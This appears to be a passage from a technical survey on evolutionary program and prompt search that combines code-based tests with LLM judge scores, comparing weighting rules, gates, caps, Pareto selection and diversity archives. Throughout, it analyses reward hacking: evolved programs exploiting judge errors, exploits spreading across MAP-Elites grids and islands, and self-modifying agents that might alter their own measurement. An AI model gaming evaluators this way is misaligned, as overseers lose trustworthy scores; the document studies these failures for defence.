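| Late | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 61% |
| All tests passed | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 100% |

The judge goes from almost no influence to complete control while its weight stays at 0.2. The tests saturate only in the last row, but the judge already has more influence than they do before then.

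One response is to divide each score by its standard deviation in every round. The pass rate then keeps its share of the influence as long as some candidates fail a test. But a candidate's fitness changes whenever the population does, so the system has to rescore the archive to keep comparisons fair. Once every candidate passes every test, the pass rate's standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible.

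In its advice on reward hacking, Google Cloud describes a search that raises one term of a weighted sum because it is easy to raise, and neglects the others. Google Cloud recommends lowering that term's weight and says that finding the right weights may take two or three trial runs. Those runs need to be long enough for the pass rates to converge, because a short trial would resemble the first row of the table, where the judge looks harmless. Calculating each score's spread among a trial's final candidates would also help, since the spread in the initial population may be misleading.

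The rule for choosing parents can also magnify late differences. The AI company Imbue (2026) uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts a candidate's score *s* into a sampling weight:

1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*s* − *m*))).

The curve is steepest at the midpoint *m*, and *k* sets how steep it is. With *k* = 10 and a midpoint fixed at 0.5, a candidate scoring 0.99 gets only 0.3% more weight than one scoring 0.96. Imbue instead sets the midpoint at a percentile of the current scores, so it rises as the population improves. With a midpoint of 0.975, the better candidate gets 16% more weight.

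Moving the midpoint keeps selection effective late in a run, which is useful if the remaining score differences reflect quality. If they come mostly from the judge, moving the midpoint strengthens selection for whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes.

### When a score only breaks ties

A user who wants the tests to outrank the judge can work out how small the judge's weight must be. Let the fitness be *C* + *wJ*, where *C* changes in steps of at least δ and *J* ranges from *J*_min to *J*_max. The hardest case for the check is a candidate that is better by one step but has the lowest possible judge score, competing with one that has the highest. The better candidate still wins if

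δ + *wJ*_min > *wJ*_max, or *w* × (*J*_max − *J*_min) < δ.

The weight times the learned score's range must therefore be smaller than the smallest meaningful step of the check.

Google Cloud's example is a program that plays matches in a tournament. The number of matches won is what matters, but many candidates win the same number, which leaves the search with no way to tell a narrow loss from a heavy one. Google Cloud suggests adding the share of available points that the program scored:

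score = matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible).

If a program's score is its number of wins plus *w* times its share of the points, *w* must be less than 1 to ensure that a program with more wins always ranks higher. This is because different win counts are at least one apart and the share of points runs from 0 to 1. With *w* = 0.5, a program with three wins and 90% of the points scores 3.45, and one with four wins and 55% of the points scores 4.275. With *w* = 3, the scores are 5.70 and 5.65, so the program with fewer wins ranks higher.

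For a pass rate on 20 tests, each test is worth 0.05. If the judge grades from 0 to 1, its weight must be below 0.05 to keep its score from outweighing a test. At a weight of 0.1, a difference of more than half the judge's scale outweighs a failed test. If the judge grades from 0 to 10, the limit is 0.005. Adding tests also lowers the limit. With 40 tests and a judge that grades from 0 to 1, it falls to 0.025, so a weight of 0.04 that was safe with 20 tests is now too high.

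Measurements such as running time are continuous. Two programs that take 100.1 and 100.2 milliseconds never tie, so a score used only to break ties would have no effect. The user can round the times to the smallest difference that matters, perhaps 5 milliseconds because repeated timings vary by about that much. However, several one-millisecond improvements may then go unrewarded until their total crosses a rounding boundary.

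Sorting is simpler than weighting. The system ranks candidates by their check results and uses the judge's score only for ties. This needs no weight and can't break when someone adds tests. But search software that accepts only one number per candidate needs the weighted form.

### Scores the LLM can see

A score with a small weight can still affect the search if it appears in the LLM's prompt. Google Cloud advises rescaling scores to a readable range such as 0 to 100, because the LLM may not treat the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ as meaningful. A tie-breaker adds little to the total by design, so the LLM may overlook its effect on the combined score. Google Cloud also recommends that the evaluator return the separate scores and penalties along with the combined score, so that the trade-offs are visible.

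Lin and colleagues tested a version of this on three document-search datasets, with three runs on each, using only measurements computed by code. When the prompt included separate measurements, such as how many relevant documents a program retrieved before reordering them, the average nDCG on held-out queries rose from 0.358 to 0.382. Adding a record of which functions each edit changed and how each measurement moved raised it to 0.403. Results varied a lot between runs, and on one dataset the separate measurements did better without the record of edits.

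Separate scores probably help most when goals conflict. In a signal-filtering task, where removing more noise makes the output respond more slowly, the full method averaged 0.698, compared with 0.651 for the system it was built on. On circle packing, which has a single score, the two scored almost the same.

A score left out of the fitness function can still reach the LLM that writes the programs if the prompt includes it. In *RankEvolve*, for example, the prompt showed each program's latency although the fitness ignored it. Showing an LLM judge's grades in this way carries a risk. If the prompt shows that programs with long comments get high grades, the LLM writing the programs may write longer comments even if the grade has no weight in the fitness.

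The evaluator in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) returns five metrics but uses only the Rand index, which measures how well a program's grouping of the data matches the known grouping, as the fitness. It only logs the others, including running time. A user who wants to monitor a judge's grade without selecting for it could log it in the same way, but should also keep the grade out of the prompt.

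### Products, minimums and caps

Some users multiply or divide scores instead of adding them, for example by setting fitness to accuracy divided by the product of latency and memory use. Google Cloud advises against such ratios because they are numerically unstable. When a program takes 1 millisecond, a timing error of half a millisecond can double its fitness. At 100 milliseconds, the same error changes fitness by about half a percent. In a weighted sum, the error has the same effect at any speed.

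Multiplying a pass rate by a judge's score avoids the problem of a small denominator and gives a candidate zero fitness if either score is zero. But failing one test out of 20 lowers an otherwise perfect program's fitness by only 5%, and a 6% higher judge's score makes up for that, so the product works as a gate only against complete failure.

Another option is to use the lower of the two scores. The fitness function that Lin and colleagues used for ranking quality and token use was

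*F* = 1 + min(*a*, *b*) + 0.05(*a* + *b*).

An equally weighted sum gives the same fitness to a program with *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0 as to one with 0.15 for both. Lin and colleagues' formula gives the first 1.015 and the second 1.165, because it mostly rewards progress on whichever goal is further behind. The small last term adds some reward for progress on the other goal.

When Lin and colleagues optimised ranking quality alone, the resulting programs used about 71,800 tokens per query and averaged an nDCG of 0.346 on held-out queries. With the combined formula, token use fell to about 12,700 and nDCG to 0.305. The reduction shows the effect of including token use in the fitness, but not whether this formula is better than a weighted sum, which they did not try.

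If *a* were a pass rate and *b* a judge's score, this rule would protect the search from inflated judge's scores mainly while the pass rate was the lower of the two. At a pass rate of 0.6, an undeserved rise in the judge's score from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the fitness. Once the program passes every test, the same rise adds 0.21, because the judge's score is now the lower one.

A cap limits how much a candidate can gain from the judge at any stage. The fitness function replaces the judge's score *J* with min(*J*, *c*), so any score above *c* counts as *c*. If the judge has a weight of 0.5 and the cap is 0.8, the judge can contribute at most 0.4. Calibration can help set the cap, since there is little reason to reward scores above the point where they stop predicting what people prefer. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, that point was 0.995.

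A cap doesn't correct errors below it. A program that deserves 0.3 can still score 0.8 by exploiting the judge's errors. Once every candidate has reached the cap and passed every test, the fitness function can't distinguish between them. The user can then stop the run or write harder tests. Raising the cap would give the search something to improve, but only in a range where the judge's grades may no longer reflect quality.

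### Combining several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors that they don't share. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of *m* judges then has an error with variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*).

Averaging the scores of three judges with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 14%, and no number of judges can bring it above 23%.

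The fitness function can also penalize disagreement between judges, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the mean. Suppose three judges give one program 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher mean, 7.0 against 6.7, but after the penalty the first scores 4.2 and the second 6.2. A program that exploits a weakness in two of the three judges therefore loses much of its advantage. Using the lowest score is stricter still, because a program must then satisfy every judge.

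Neither rule helps when the judges make the same mistake, as Zhou's panel often did with plausible wrong answers. A disagreement penalty can even make this worse, because it favours an error the judges share over a correct judgement that only some of them make. It also penalises valuable but unusual programs when only some judges score them highly.

Consistency is easy to measure, so a fitness function can end up rewarding it for its own sake. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used OpenEvolve to improve the prompts of LLM judges. The fitness function rewarded prompts whose scores varied little and stayed close to a reference score for each case. Each reference score was the average of ten runs of the initial prompt, so a judge could become more consistent by reproducing that prompt's average mistakes more closely.

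Di Ventra and colleagues (2026) describe a system that has LLMs write several objective functions and combines them by voting, with weights based on correlation. The aim is a stable measure that can correct itself as research progresses. If the weights favour functions that agree with the rest, they will amplify an error that most of the functions share, because any function without the error will get less weight.

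### Keeping the scores separate

A search can also keep the scores separate. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Pareto selection keeps these candidates and draws parents from them. It compares candidates on one metric at a time, so the user doesn't need to choose weights or put the metrics on a common scale.

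When an evaluator returns several named scores, AlphaEvolve keeps the best program for each metric and a running Pareto front. According to Google Cloud, it varies which metrics it uses to choose parents and can also choose parents from the front. It still reports progress by a single main score. GEPA applies a similar idea to individual test examples instead of metrics.

A search can keep scores separate and also combine them. *EvoRank* (2026) evolves programs that rank search results, and keeps a Pareto front over two measures of ranking quality and one of revenue. It uses a combined score only to break ties.

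Keeping the scores separate doesn't protect the search from an unreliable judge. If one candidate has a higher judge score than all the others, none of them can dominate it, so it stays on the Pareto front even if it fails most of the tests. A program that exploits the judge can therefore survive, be selected as a parent and appear in prompts. An equally weighted sum might have eliminated it for its failed tests.

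Pareto selection can also come to depend on the judge's score alone when the tests saturate. If every candidate passes every test and the judge's score is the only other metric, the front contains only the candidates with the highest judge score.

Each additional metric gives candidates another way to stay on the front. If metrics are independent and candidates differ at random, the average size of the front among 100 candidates is as follows.

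| Number of metrics | Candidates on the front |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

With ten metrics, Pareto selection rejects hardly any candidates. Real metrics often rise and fall together, which makes the Pareto front smaller, but competing goals make it larger. Google Cloud recommends using three to five metrics and combining or dropping the rest. This limit matters when an LLM judge separately grades clarity, structure, style and tone. If each grade is its own metric, a candidate has four ways to survive through a judge's error, and averaging the grades first reduces that to one.

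Novikov and colleagues suggest that using several metrics can help a search by keeping its programs varied. Metrics computed by code, such as speed on small inputs and speed on large ones, can provide this variety without a judge.

Google also suggests starting with a single combined score because it is easier to understand and debug. A user can still return the separate scores and switch to Pareto selection if the search keeps producing similar programs. Applying the gates first keeps invalid programs off the Pareto front. If the judge's score is used only as a veto or tie-breaker, and not as one of the metrics, the program with the highest judge score is no longer guaranteed a place on the front.

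### Four candidates under each rule

An example with four programs shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Code measures each program's pass rate on 20 tests, and an LLM judge grades each program from 0 to 1. The third column of scores weights the two equally. The fourth adds 0.04 times the judge's score to the pass rate, which meets the tie-breaker condition because passing one more test adds 0.05.

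| Program | What it is like | Pass rate | Judge's score | Equal weights | Tie-breaker of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Correct, but the judge dislikes it | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 1.016 |
| Q | Fails one test | 0.95 | 0.98 | **0.965** | 0.989 |
| R | Has a flaw that no test covers | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.950 | **1.036** |
| S | Fails eight tests | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.640 |

With equal weights, Q scores highest. Its failed test lowers its score by 0.025 relative to R, but its higher grade from the judge adds 0.04. Using the grade only as a tie-breaker puts R first, because no grade can offset a failed test. A gate that requires a pass rate of 1.00 removes Q and S, and R then ranks above P on the judge's grade.

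The user wants program P, but changing the weights can't make it win. If the two weights add up to 1, S wins when the weight on the pass rate is below about 0.05, Q wins between there and about 0.62, and R wins above that, except at 1, where it ties with P. Pareto selection keeps Q, R and S but drops P, because R has the same pass rate and a higher grade.

Now suppose the user adds a test for R's flaw, and the other three programs pass it. R's pass rate falls to 20/21, or about 0.95.

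| Rule | Choice with 20 tests | Choice with 21 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Q | Q |
| Pass rate × judge's score | Q | Q |
| Lower of the two scores | Q | Q |
| Equal weights, judge capped at 0.80 | R | Q and R tie |
| Tie-breaker of 0.04 | R | P |
| Gate at 1.00, then judge's score | R | P |
| Pareto front | Keeps Q, R and S | Keeps P, Q and S |

With the new test, both the gate and the tie-breaker select P. Equal weighting still ranks Q above P, because P's low judge score reduces its total far more than a failed test reduces Q's. With 20 tests, the cap looked as good as the gate only because it happened to remove enough of Q's advantage. The Pareto front now includes P, but it still includes S, which fails eight tests.

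A better judge could achieve the same result with the original 20 tests. If it detected R's flaw and gave R 0.30 instead of 0.90, the gate and the tie-breaker would both choose P. Weights and gates can protect only the qualities that the checks measure, so protecting anything else requires better checks or a better judge.

### Evidence for choosing a rule

A brief search found no experiment that ran the same evolutionary search with different rules for combining a verifiable check and a learned score, though one may exist. The advice on weights, sums and how many metrics to use therefore rests mostly on arithmetic and on Google's experience with its own system. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues did a related comparison of constraint rules, but all the scores in it were calculated exactly.

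Huang and colleagues ran the closest comparison involving LLM judges, though outside an evolutionary search. They evaluated each case with distilled programs and passed it to a live LLM judge if the programs' verdict was too uncertain. By varying this uncertainty threshold, they tested the range from using only the programs to using only the judge, for each of 19 judges. The combination could be more accurate than the judge alone while sending it fewer than half of the cases. However, the programs and the judge both produced learned scores, and neither was tested on candidates that a search had selected for exploiting it.

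If the system saves every candidate's separate scores, users can rank the candidates from a trial run on their own problem under several rules without running any program again. People who don't know which rule chose which program can then compare the winners. This would reveal a case like Q's, where a rule prefers a program with a known fault. It can't show which programs the search would have found under another rule, because the rule used in the trial run also decided which candidates became parents. Testing that requires several runs per rule to average out chance, all with the same starting program and budget.

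## Keeping the population diverse

If a search always breeds from its highest scorers, its population soon fills with close relatives of one program. The search then stalls if that program's approach can't be improved much further. Most new candidates may also exploit the same evaluation error, if that is how the original program got its score. Researchers developed diversity mechanisms mainly to prevent stalling, but people sometimes expect them to limit the exploitation of evaluation errors as well.

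### Novelty scores and minimal criteria

A *novelty term* is a reward or admission rule that favours candidates unlike those already in the archive. The most direct version measures how far a candidate lies from its closest neighbours. The system describes each program by a few numbers, such as its running time and memory use, and calculates the distance from a new candidate *x* to every program in the archive. It then averages the *k* smallest distances, *d*₁ to *d*_k, and adds the result to the candidate's score *S*:

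*N*(*x*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_k) / *k*

*F*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) + *λN*(*x*).

Suppose *k* is 3 and *λ* is 0.5. One of the courier company's planners scores 0.90, and its nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, so its novelty is 0.04 and its fitness is 0.92. Another scores 0.75, but its neighbours lie at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, so its novelty is 0.40 and its fitness is 0.95. The second planner ranks higher because its greater novelty outweighs its lower score.

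An exploit gets the diversity bonus while it is rare and loses it as copies accumulate. But if the bonus never exceeds 0.2, losing it doesn't offset the 0.5 that the exploit adds to the score.

*Novelty search* ignores the score and ranks candidates only by how much they differ from others. This removes the reward for an inflated score, but also the reward for working correctly. To keep selecting for programs that work, a search can add a *minimal criterion*, which removes candidates that fail some basic condition, such as delivering every parcel, before the rest are ranked by novelty. If the condition is a minimum score from an LLM judge, the criterion works like a veto and can likewise let through a bad candidate whose score is inflated above the pass mark.

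The drawback is that the search does not favour shorter routes once a planner meets the criterion. Minimal criteria therefore seem most useful after the tests have saturated. The search could then rank correct programs by novelty instead of by the judge's score, and the user could choose from a varied set at the end.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used a language model's quality score as a minimal criterion for generated texts. The criterion considerably improved the results of a search that admitted texts sharing few word sequences with earlier ones. In another search, which measured novelty on traits such as sentiment, it helped in only one of four writing tasks. The paper also used the same model's quality scores to measure the results, so this comparison can't show whether people would have preferred the texts.

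### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites (short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites") sorts candidates into a grid by their traits and keeps the best one in each cell. Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, describe the standard loop:

1. Pick one of the stored programs at random, giving each the same chance.
2. Alter it to make a new candidate.
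3. Measure the candidate's fitness and its traits, which determine its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, store the candidate. If not, replace the program there only if the candidate has a higher fitness.

The courier company could divide its planners into 20 cells, using five ranges of planning time and four ranges for the number of vans. A slow planner that uses few vans then competes only with similar planners, so it survives even if a faster one scores higher. Unlike the metrics on a Pareto front, the traits that define the cells don't have to be things the user wants more or less of.

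*RankEvolve* uses two traits, the length of the code and its edit distance from the rest of the population. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Poudel and colleagues also used code length, but paired it with a distance between embeddings of the code. These traits work for almost any problem, but they describe how a program is written rather than what it does.

### Islands

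An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately. The system picks an island, draws a parent from it and adds the child to the same island. Occasionally it copies some of the best programs to neighbouring islands, which is called *migration*. Less migration keeps the islands different for longer, but useful ideas take longer to spread.

Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, has five islands arranged in a ring, with at most five programs on each. After every 50 programs, it copies the top 10% of each island, presumably a single program, to the adjacent islands. In *RankEvolve*, each island has its own MAP-Elites grid, and a program that has migrated once can't migrate again.

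Populations on separate islands can still become alike. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes a search for cosmology algorithms that used both islands and a MAP-Elites grid. In several early runs, every island converged on nearly identical programs. Trials of 30 to 50 generations were enough to reveal the problem, so a user can check for it before starting a full run.

### Fewer repeat parents and near copies

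Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, add two mechanisms to an island model. The first favours parents that score well and have had few children. If program *i* has fitness *F*_i and *N*_i children, and the median fitness on its island is *F*_med, its chance of becoming the next parent is

*p*_i = *s*_i*h*_i / Σ_j *s*_j*h*_j,

where

*s*_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(*F*_i − *F*_med))) and *h*_i = 1 / (1 + *N*_i).

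Here *λ* sets how strongly fitness counts. With *λ* = 10, three programs might have the following chances.

| Program | Fitness | Children so far | *s* | *h* | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 21.0% |
| B | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 53.5% |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 25.5% |

Without the adjustment for children, program A would have a 59% chance.

The second mechanism rejects near copies before the system runs them. An embedding model turns the editable part of each program into a vector. The system compares the new program's vector with those of the other programs on its island using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, an LLM decides whether the new program differs meaningfully from the earlier ones.

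An LLM has to make this decision because a tiny edit can matter a lot. The exploit that Poudel and colleagues found came from deleting a few characters, and the repair put them back. Both edits would probably exceed the threshold, so a filter without the LLM would reject the repair along with the exploit.

Lange and colleagues tested each mechanism on the 26-circle packing problem. Always altering the initial program gave the worst results. Always breeding from the best program worked well at first but soon levelled off, while the weighted rule kept improving. Rejecting near copies by similarity alone worked much better than accepting every program, and adding a second check by the LLM helped only a little more. In a separate comparison, choosing among several program-writing LLMs according to their past success worked better than using one LLM or a fixed mixture.

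With these mechanisms, ShinkaEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's published result on this problem after running fewer than 150 programs. Because code computes the score, the ablations measure how quickly the search improves but don't test how it performs with an unreliable judge. The mechanisms can't supply ideas that the LLM doesn't propose. On ten programming-contest problems, ShinkaEvolve improved the starting solutions by about 2.3% on average, but the new programs used algorithms close to the original ones.

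Requiring variants to pass a test before they enter the archive can limit diversity further. Poudel and colleagues ran 500 iterations from a starting policy very different from the successful ones. The best variant scored 6.2, below the 45 needed to pass the quick test. No variant could enter the archive, so the grid and the islands had no variants to preserve.

### The case for containment

The argument that diversity limits exploitation rests on how parents are selected. Gozel's search, for example, kept the best two of every eight candidates. If two candidates share an exploit and outscore the rest, they become the only parents of the next round. In a 20-cell grid, by contrast, an exploit that occupies one cell supplies only 5% of the parents, however high its score.

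| Selection rule | Parents that carry the exploit |
|---|---|
| Best two of eight, both with the exploit | 100% |
| Five islands drawn equally often, one taken over by the exploit | 20% |
| ShinkaEvolve's weights, one exploit among 20 programs without children | About 10% |
| MAP-Elites, one cell of 20 | 5% |

In ShinkaEvolve, *s* can't exceed 1, and it is 0.5 for a program with the median score. An exploit that scores 10¹⁰ therefore gets at most twice the weight of a median program with the same number of children. Under FunSearch's formula, the same exploit could be selected in nearly every draw.

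Containing an exploit also keeps legitimate programs available. If someone adds a check for the exploit halfway through a run, the search can continue from the programs in the grid's 19 unaffected cells. A search that bred only from the two exploiting candidates would have to go back to an earlier copy of its archive.

### How an exploit gets out

These percentages hold only while the exploit stays where it began. On a grid, its children may have different traits and so land in other cells, where their inflated scores let them displace legitimate programs.

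Suppose every child of a candidate that uses an exploit inherits the exploit and lands at random in one of the grid's 20 cells. Starting from one cell, the exploit fills half the grid after about 70 candidates on average and all of it after about 140. If only one child in ten lands at random and the rest stay in their parent's cell, the averages rise to about 690 and 1,420. A long run produces thousands of candidates, so the grid may only delay the takeover.

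Migration has a similar effect. With Vesper's settings, an exploit at the top of one island can reach both neighbours at the first migration and the remaining two islands at the second, so all five may have it within 100 programs. ShinkaEvolve doesn't let an island's best program migrate, which can hold back the exploit itself but not a child with the second-highest score. *RankEvolve* limits each program to one migration, but this limit doesn't apply to the program's children either.

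ShinkaEvolve's preference for parents with few children has a similar gap, because it counts a program's children, not uses of an exploit. A program with nine children has its weight cut to a tenth, but the rule doesn't reduce the weight of its new children, which have none of their own. If they all inherit the exploit, the family becomes more likely to supply the next parent as it grows. Once the family makes up more than half of an island, it also inflates the median score, so legitimate programs with much lower scores get a weight close to zero. Rejecting near copies slows this growth, but a child can keep the exploit and rewrite the rest of the program.

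An exploit can do damage even if it stays in its cell. When an edit changes only a few characters, the new program has almost the same length and embedding as its parent, so it usually belongs in the same cell. If the edit creates an exploit, step 4 of the MAP-Elites loop replaces the legitimate parent with it, and a legitimate program can then replace the exploit only by beating its inflated score. Traits based on behaviour would put some exploits in different cells from their parents. In the cache experiment, using the number of entries a policy kept as a trait would have done this. But a user who thought of measuring that number could have made it a check instead.

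In Poudel and colleagues' long run, an exploit displaced a legitimate policy despite both kinds of protection. The run used 12 islands, each with its own grid, and the exploit arose on a different island from the policy. When choosing parents, the system favoured recent programs with high fitness, whereas the 5% figure assumes that parents are drawn equally from all the cells. When an island was full, the system discarded the programs with the lowest fitness. Both rules gave the exploit an advantage.

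Trying to increase diversity can also produce more exploits. Cheng and colleagues found that full rewrites led to more frequent and subtler exploits than small edits did. They recommend full rewrites only when the search needs larger changes.

### Unusual candidates and unreliable scores

Novelty rewards and empty archive cells favour candidates unlike the existing ones, which are often also unlike the scoring model's training data. If the model makes larger errors on unfamiliar programs, a novelty term steers the search towards the programs it scores least accurately.

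In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, an early demonstration of how far such errors can go, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images using an image classifier's confidence as the fitness. They used MAP-Elites with one cell for each class, such as "starfish" or "baseball", and each cell kept the image that the classifier most confidently assigned to that class.

In each run against a classifier of handwritten digits, evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits but were classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with images evolved pixel by pixel. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was about 22%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. When evolution instead altered small networks that generate regular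 patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images scored at least 99.99%, and people who didn't know the intended class couldn't recognise them.

The grid filled with different exploits. Closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often received similar images, which suggests that an exploit found for one class had spread to the others. Separate runs found different images for the same classes, so the classifier had many weaknesses. Some images also fooled a second classifier with a different design. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit classifier many times to recognise the fooling images, but evolution still found new ones.

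The paper reports that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same result as MAP-Elites, but doesn't show the data. The classifier both assigned each image to a cell and scored it, so the experiment doesn't test a grid whose traits are independent of the classifier. It does show that keeping a varied archive doesn't protect against a learned score that has errors in every cell.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to collect exploits of a model that grades mathematical reasoning, keeping the strongest exploit in each cell of the archive.

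### What people thought of the evolved texts

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, from 2023, comes closest to comparing searches with and without a diversity mechanism under the same LLM judge. In its system, QDAIF, one language model wrote each new text after reading examples from the archive, and another scored the text's quality and placed it on a grid. The tasks included opinion pieces about eating vegetables, arranged from negative to positive, and stories about a spy and a politician, arranged from horror to romance or from tragic to happy endings. Each of these scales had 20 cells, and each run produced 2,000 texts.

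The human raters saw texts from the final collections without knowing which method had produced them. The averages below cover three tasks.

| Method | How it chose examples for the next prompt | Human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Always the same hand-written examples | 4.13 |
| QDAIF | From the best text in each cell | 3.90 |
| Quality only | From the 100 texts the judge scored highest | 3.53 |
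| Shuffled prompt | The same hand-written examples in varying order | 3.50 |
| Random search | From all the texts so far | 3.30 |

QDAIF's 0.37-point advantage over the quality-only search is consistent with diversity limiting exploitation. But each average comes from only 15 texts, five from one run per task, and two people rating the same text differed by 0.9 points on average. Shuffling the examples in the fixed prompt lowered the rating by 0.63 points, more than QDAIF's advantage. The raters were also some of the paper's authors and their colleagues.

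The fixed prompt received the highest rating even though it involved no breeding. QDAIF covered more of the grid with texts the judge liked, which was its purpose, but on average people didn't prefer its texts to those from the fixed prompt.

The starting texts made a much larger difference. QDAIF's average rating was 3.90 when it began with hand-written examples and 2.23 when it began with texts the model had written itself, although the judge's total scores for the two versions overlapped. The paper suggests that the second version may have found unusual texts across the grid that scored well with the judge but read badly. Both versions used the same mechanism and judge, so the grid alone doesn't explain the better result.

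An appendix compares embedding scores with a language model's scores while keeping the grid the same. The embedding scores were easier to exploit. With hand-written starting examples and the usual method of writing new texts, the average human rating was 1.7 with embeddings and 3.2 with the language model. All of these searches used MAP-Elites, so a diverse archive didn't make up for a score that was easy to exploit.

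### Traits that a model measures

When a model measures the traits, errors can give a candidate a place on the grid as well as a higher score. An empty cell accepts any candidate that passes the gates, so a single misreading can put a candidate there. Suppose the courier company uses an LLM to sort its route notes from informal to formal. Adding "Formal instructions:" to the start of otherwise unchanged notes might move them into an empty cell, where they would stay until a better candidate replaced them.

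In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the model's labels for genre, ending or sentiment matched one human rater's 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same label, the model matched it 82% of the time. The model's labels were therefore a reasonable measure of these traits, at least for the texts the raters saw.

A trait can also distort the candidates even when it is judged correctly. In the paper, the search arranged stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero. It filled the cells correctly, but many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which a reader would want to see.

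A user can learn the traits from people instead of choosing them. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show a person three candidates and ask which of two is more like the third. They then train a model to place each candidate at a point *z*, so that similar candidates lie close together. If the person considers candidate 1 more like candidate 2 than candidate 3, the training reduces

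max(0, *m* + *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂) − *D*(*z*₁, *z*₃)),

where *D* is distance and *m* is a margin. The penalty is zero once candidate 3 is farther from candidate 1 than candidate 2 is, by at least *m*. The coordinates of *z* serve as the traits.

The first judgements come from random, mostly poor candidates, so the resulting traits may describe later candidates badly. Ding and colleagues therefore collect new judgements during the search, retrain the model and sort the archive again. On standard robotics tasks, this worked as well as using traits designed by experts.

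Traits that code can compute, such as the number of vans or the planning time, are not affected by the model's errors. They are also easy to recompute for the whole archive if the user changes the grid.

### Recent runs without a control

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of diversity on exploitation. In the cache experiment by Poudel and colleagues, an exploit took over despite islands and grids. The experiment had no comparison run without them, so it doesn't show whether they delayed the takeover.

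In the most favourable case, from Ishibashi and colleagues, the exploits that stayed in the pool didn't lower the best valid scores. The five islands may have helped, but every Vesper run used them, so their effect can't be isolated. Protection within an island may also have been weak. If Vesper applies its parent-selection rule to each island of five, a single exploit at the top supplies 70% of that island's parents.

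In *MadEvolve*, the grid and islands helped to keep competing approaches alive, but a change to the evaluator is what effectively ended the exploitation.

A direct test would run the same search with and without a grid or islands, several times each, on a score with a known fault, and count the exploits over time. The cache problem would suit this test well because researchers could leave the original evaluator's fault in place and use the number of entries a policy kept as a held-out check.

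## Evolving prompts and agents

Evolving a prompt or an agent uses the same loop as evolving a program, but the evaluator has less evidence for scoring each candidate. The user often has only a few dozen labelled cases, because people had to write the labels. The outputs are often explanations or edits with no single correct wording, so an LLM judge may have to decide whether each case passes. The pass rate is then partly a learned score, even though it looks like a count made by code. An agent also acts while it is being tested, so if it can open files or change its own code, it may be able to reach the answers or alter the measurement.

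Testing on a small number of cases can overstate improvement even when code does all the scoring. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 38.0% of 50 programming tasks, compared with 14.0% for the first agent. On the full benchmark, the first agent scored almost the same, 14.2%, but the best scored only 30.7%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Some of that drop may be chance, but selection makes it likely because it favors agents that were lucky on those 50 tasks.

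### Choosing parents case by case

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt search designed to learn a lot from few cases. GEPA divides the training cases into two sets. It runs a parent on a small batch from the first set, and an LLM reads the logs, scores and written feedback, then rewrites one of the parent's prompts. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on the whole second set and adds it to the archive.

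GEPA's evaluator produces written feedback along with the score. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, the feedback lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found, whereas a score of 0 would show only that the answer was wrong. If people have graded the outputs, GEPA can also use their written explanations as feedback.

To choose a parent, GEPA finds the best score on each case in the second set and keeps the candidates that achieved it. It removes any that another candidate dominates, then draws a parent from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of cases on which that candidate has the best score. Suppose three prompts have these scores.

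| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 25% |
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0% |

GEPA breeds most often from P because P leads on three cases, but it can still breed from Q, which does better on the fourth. A search that always bred from the candidate with the highest average would use only Q.

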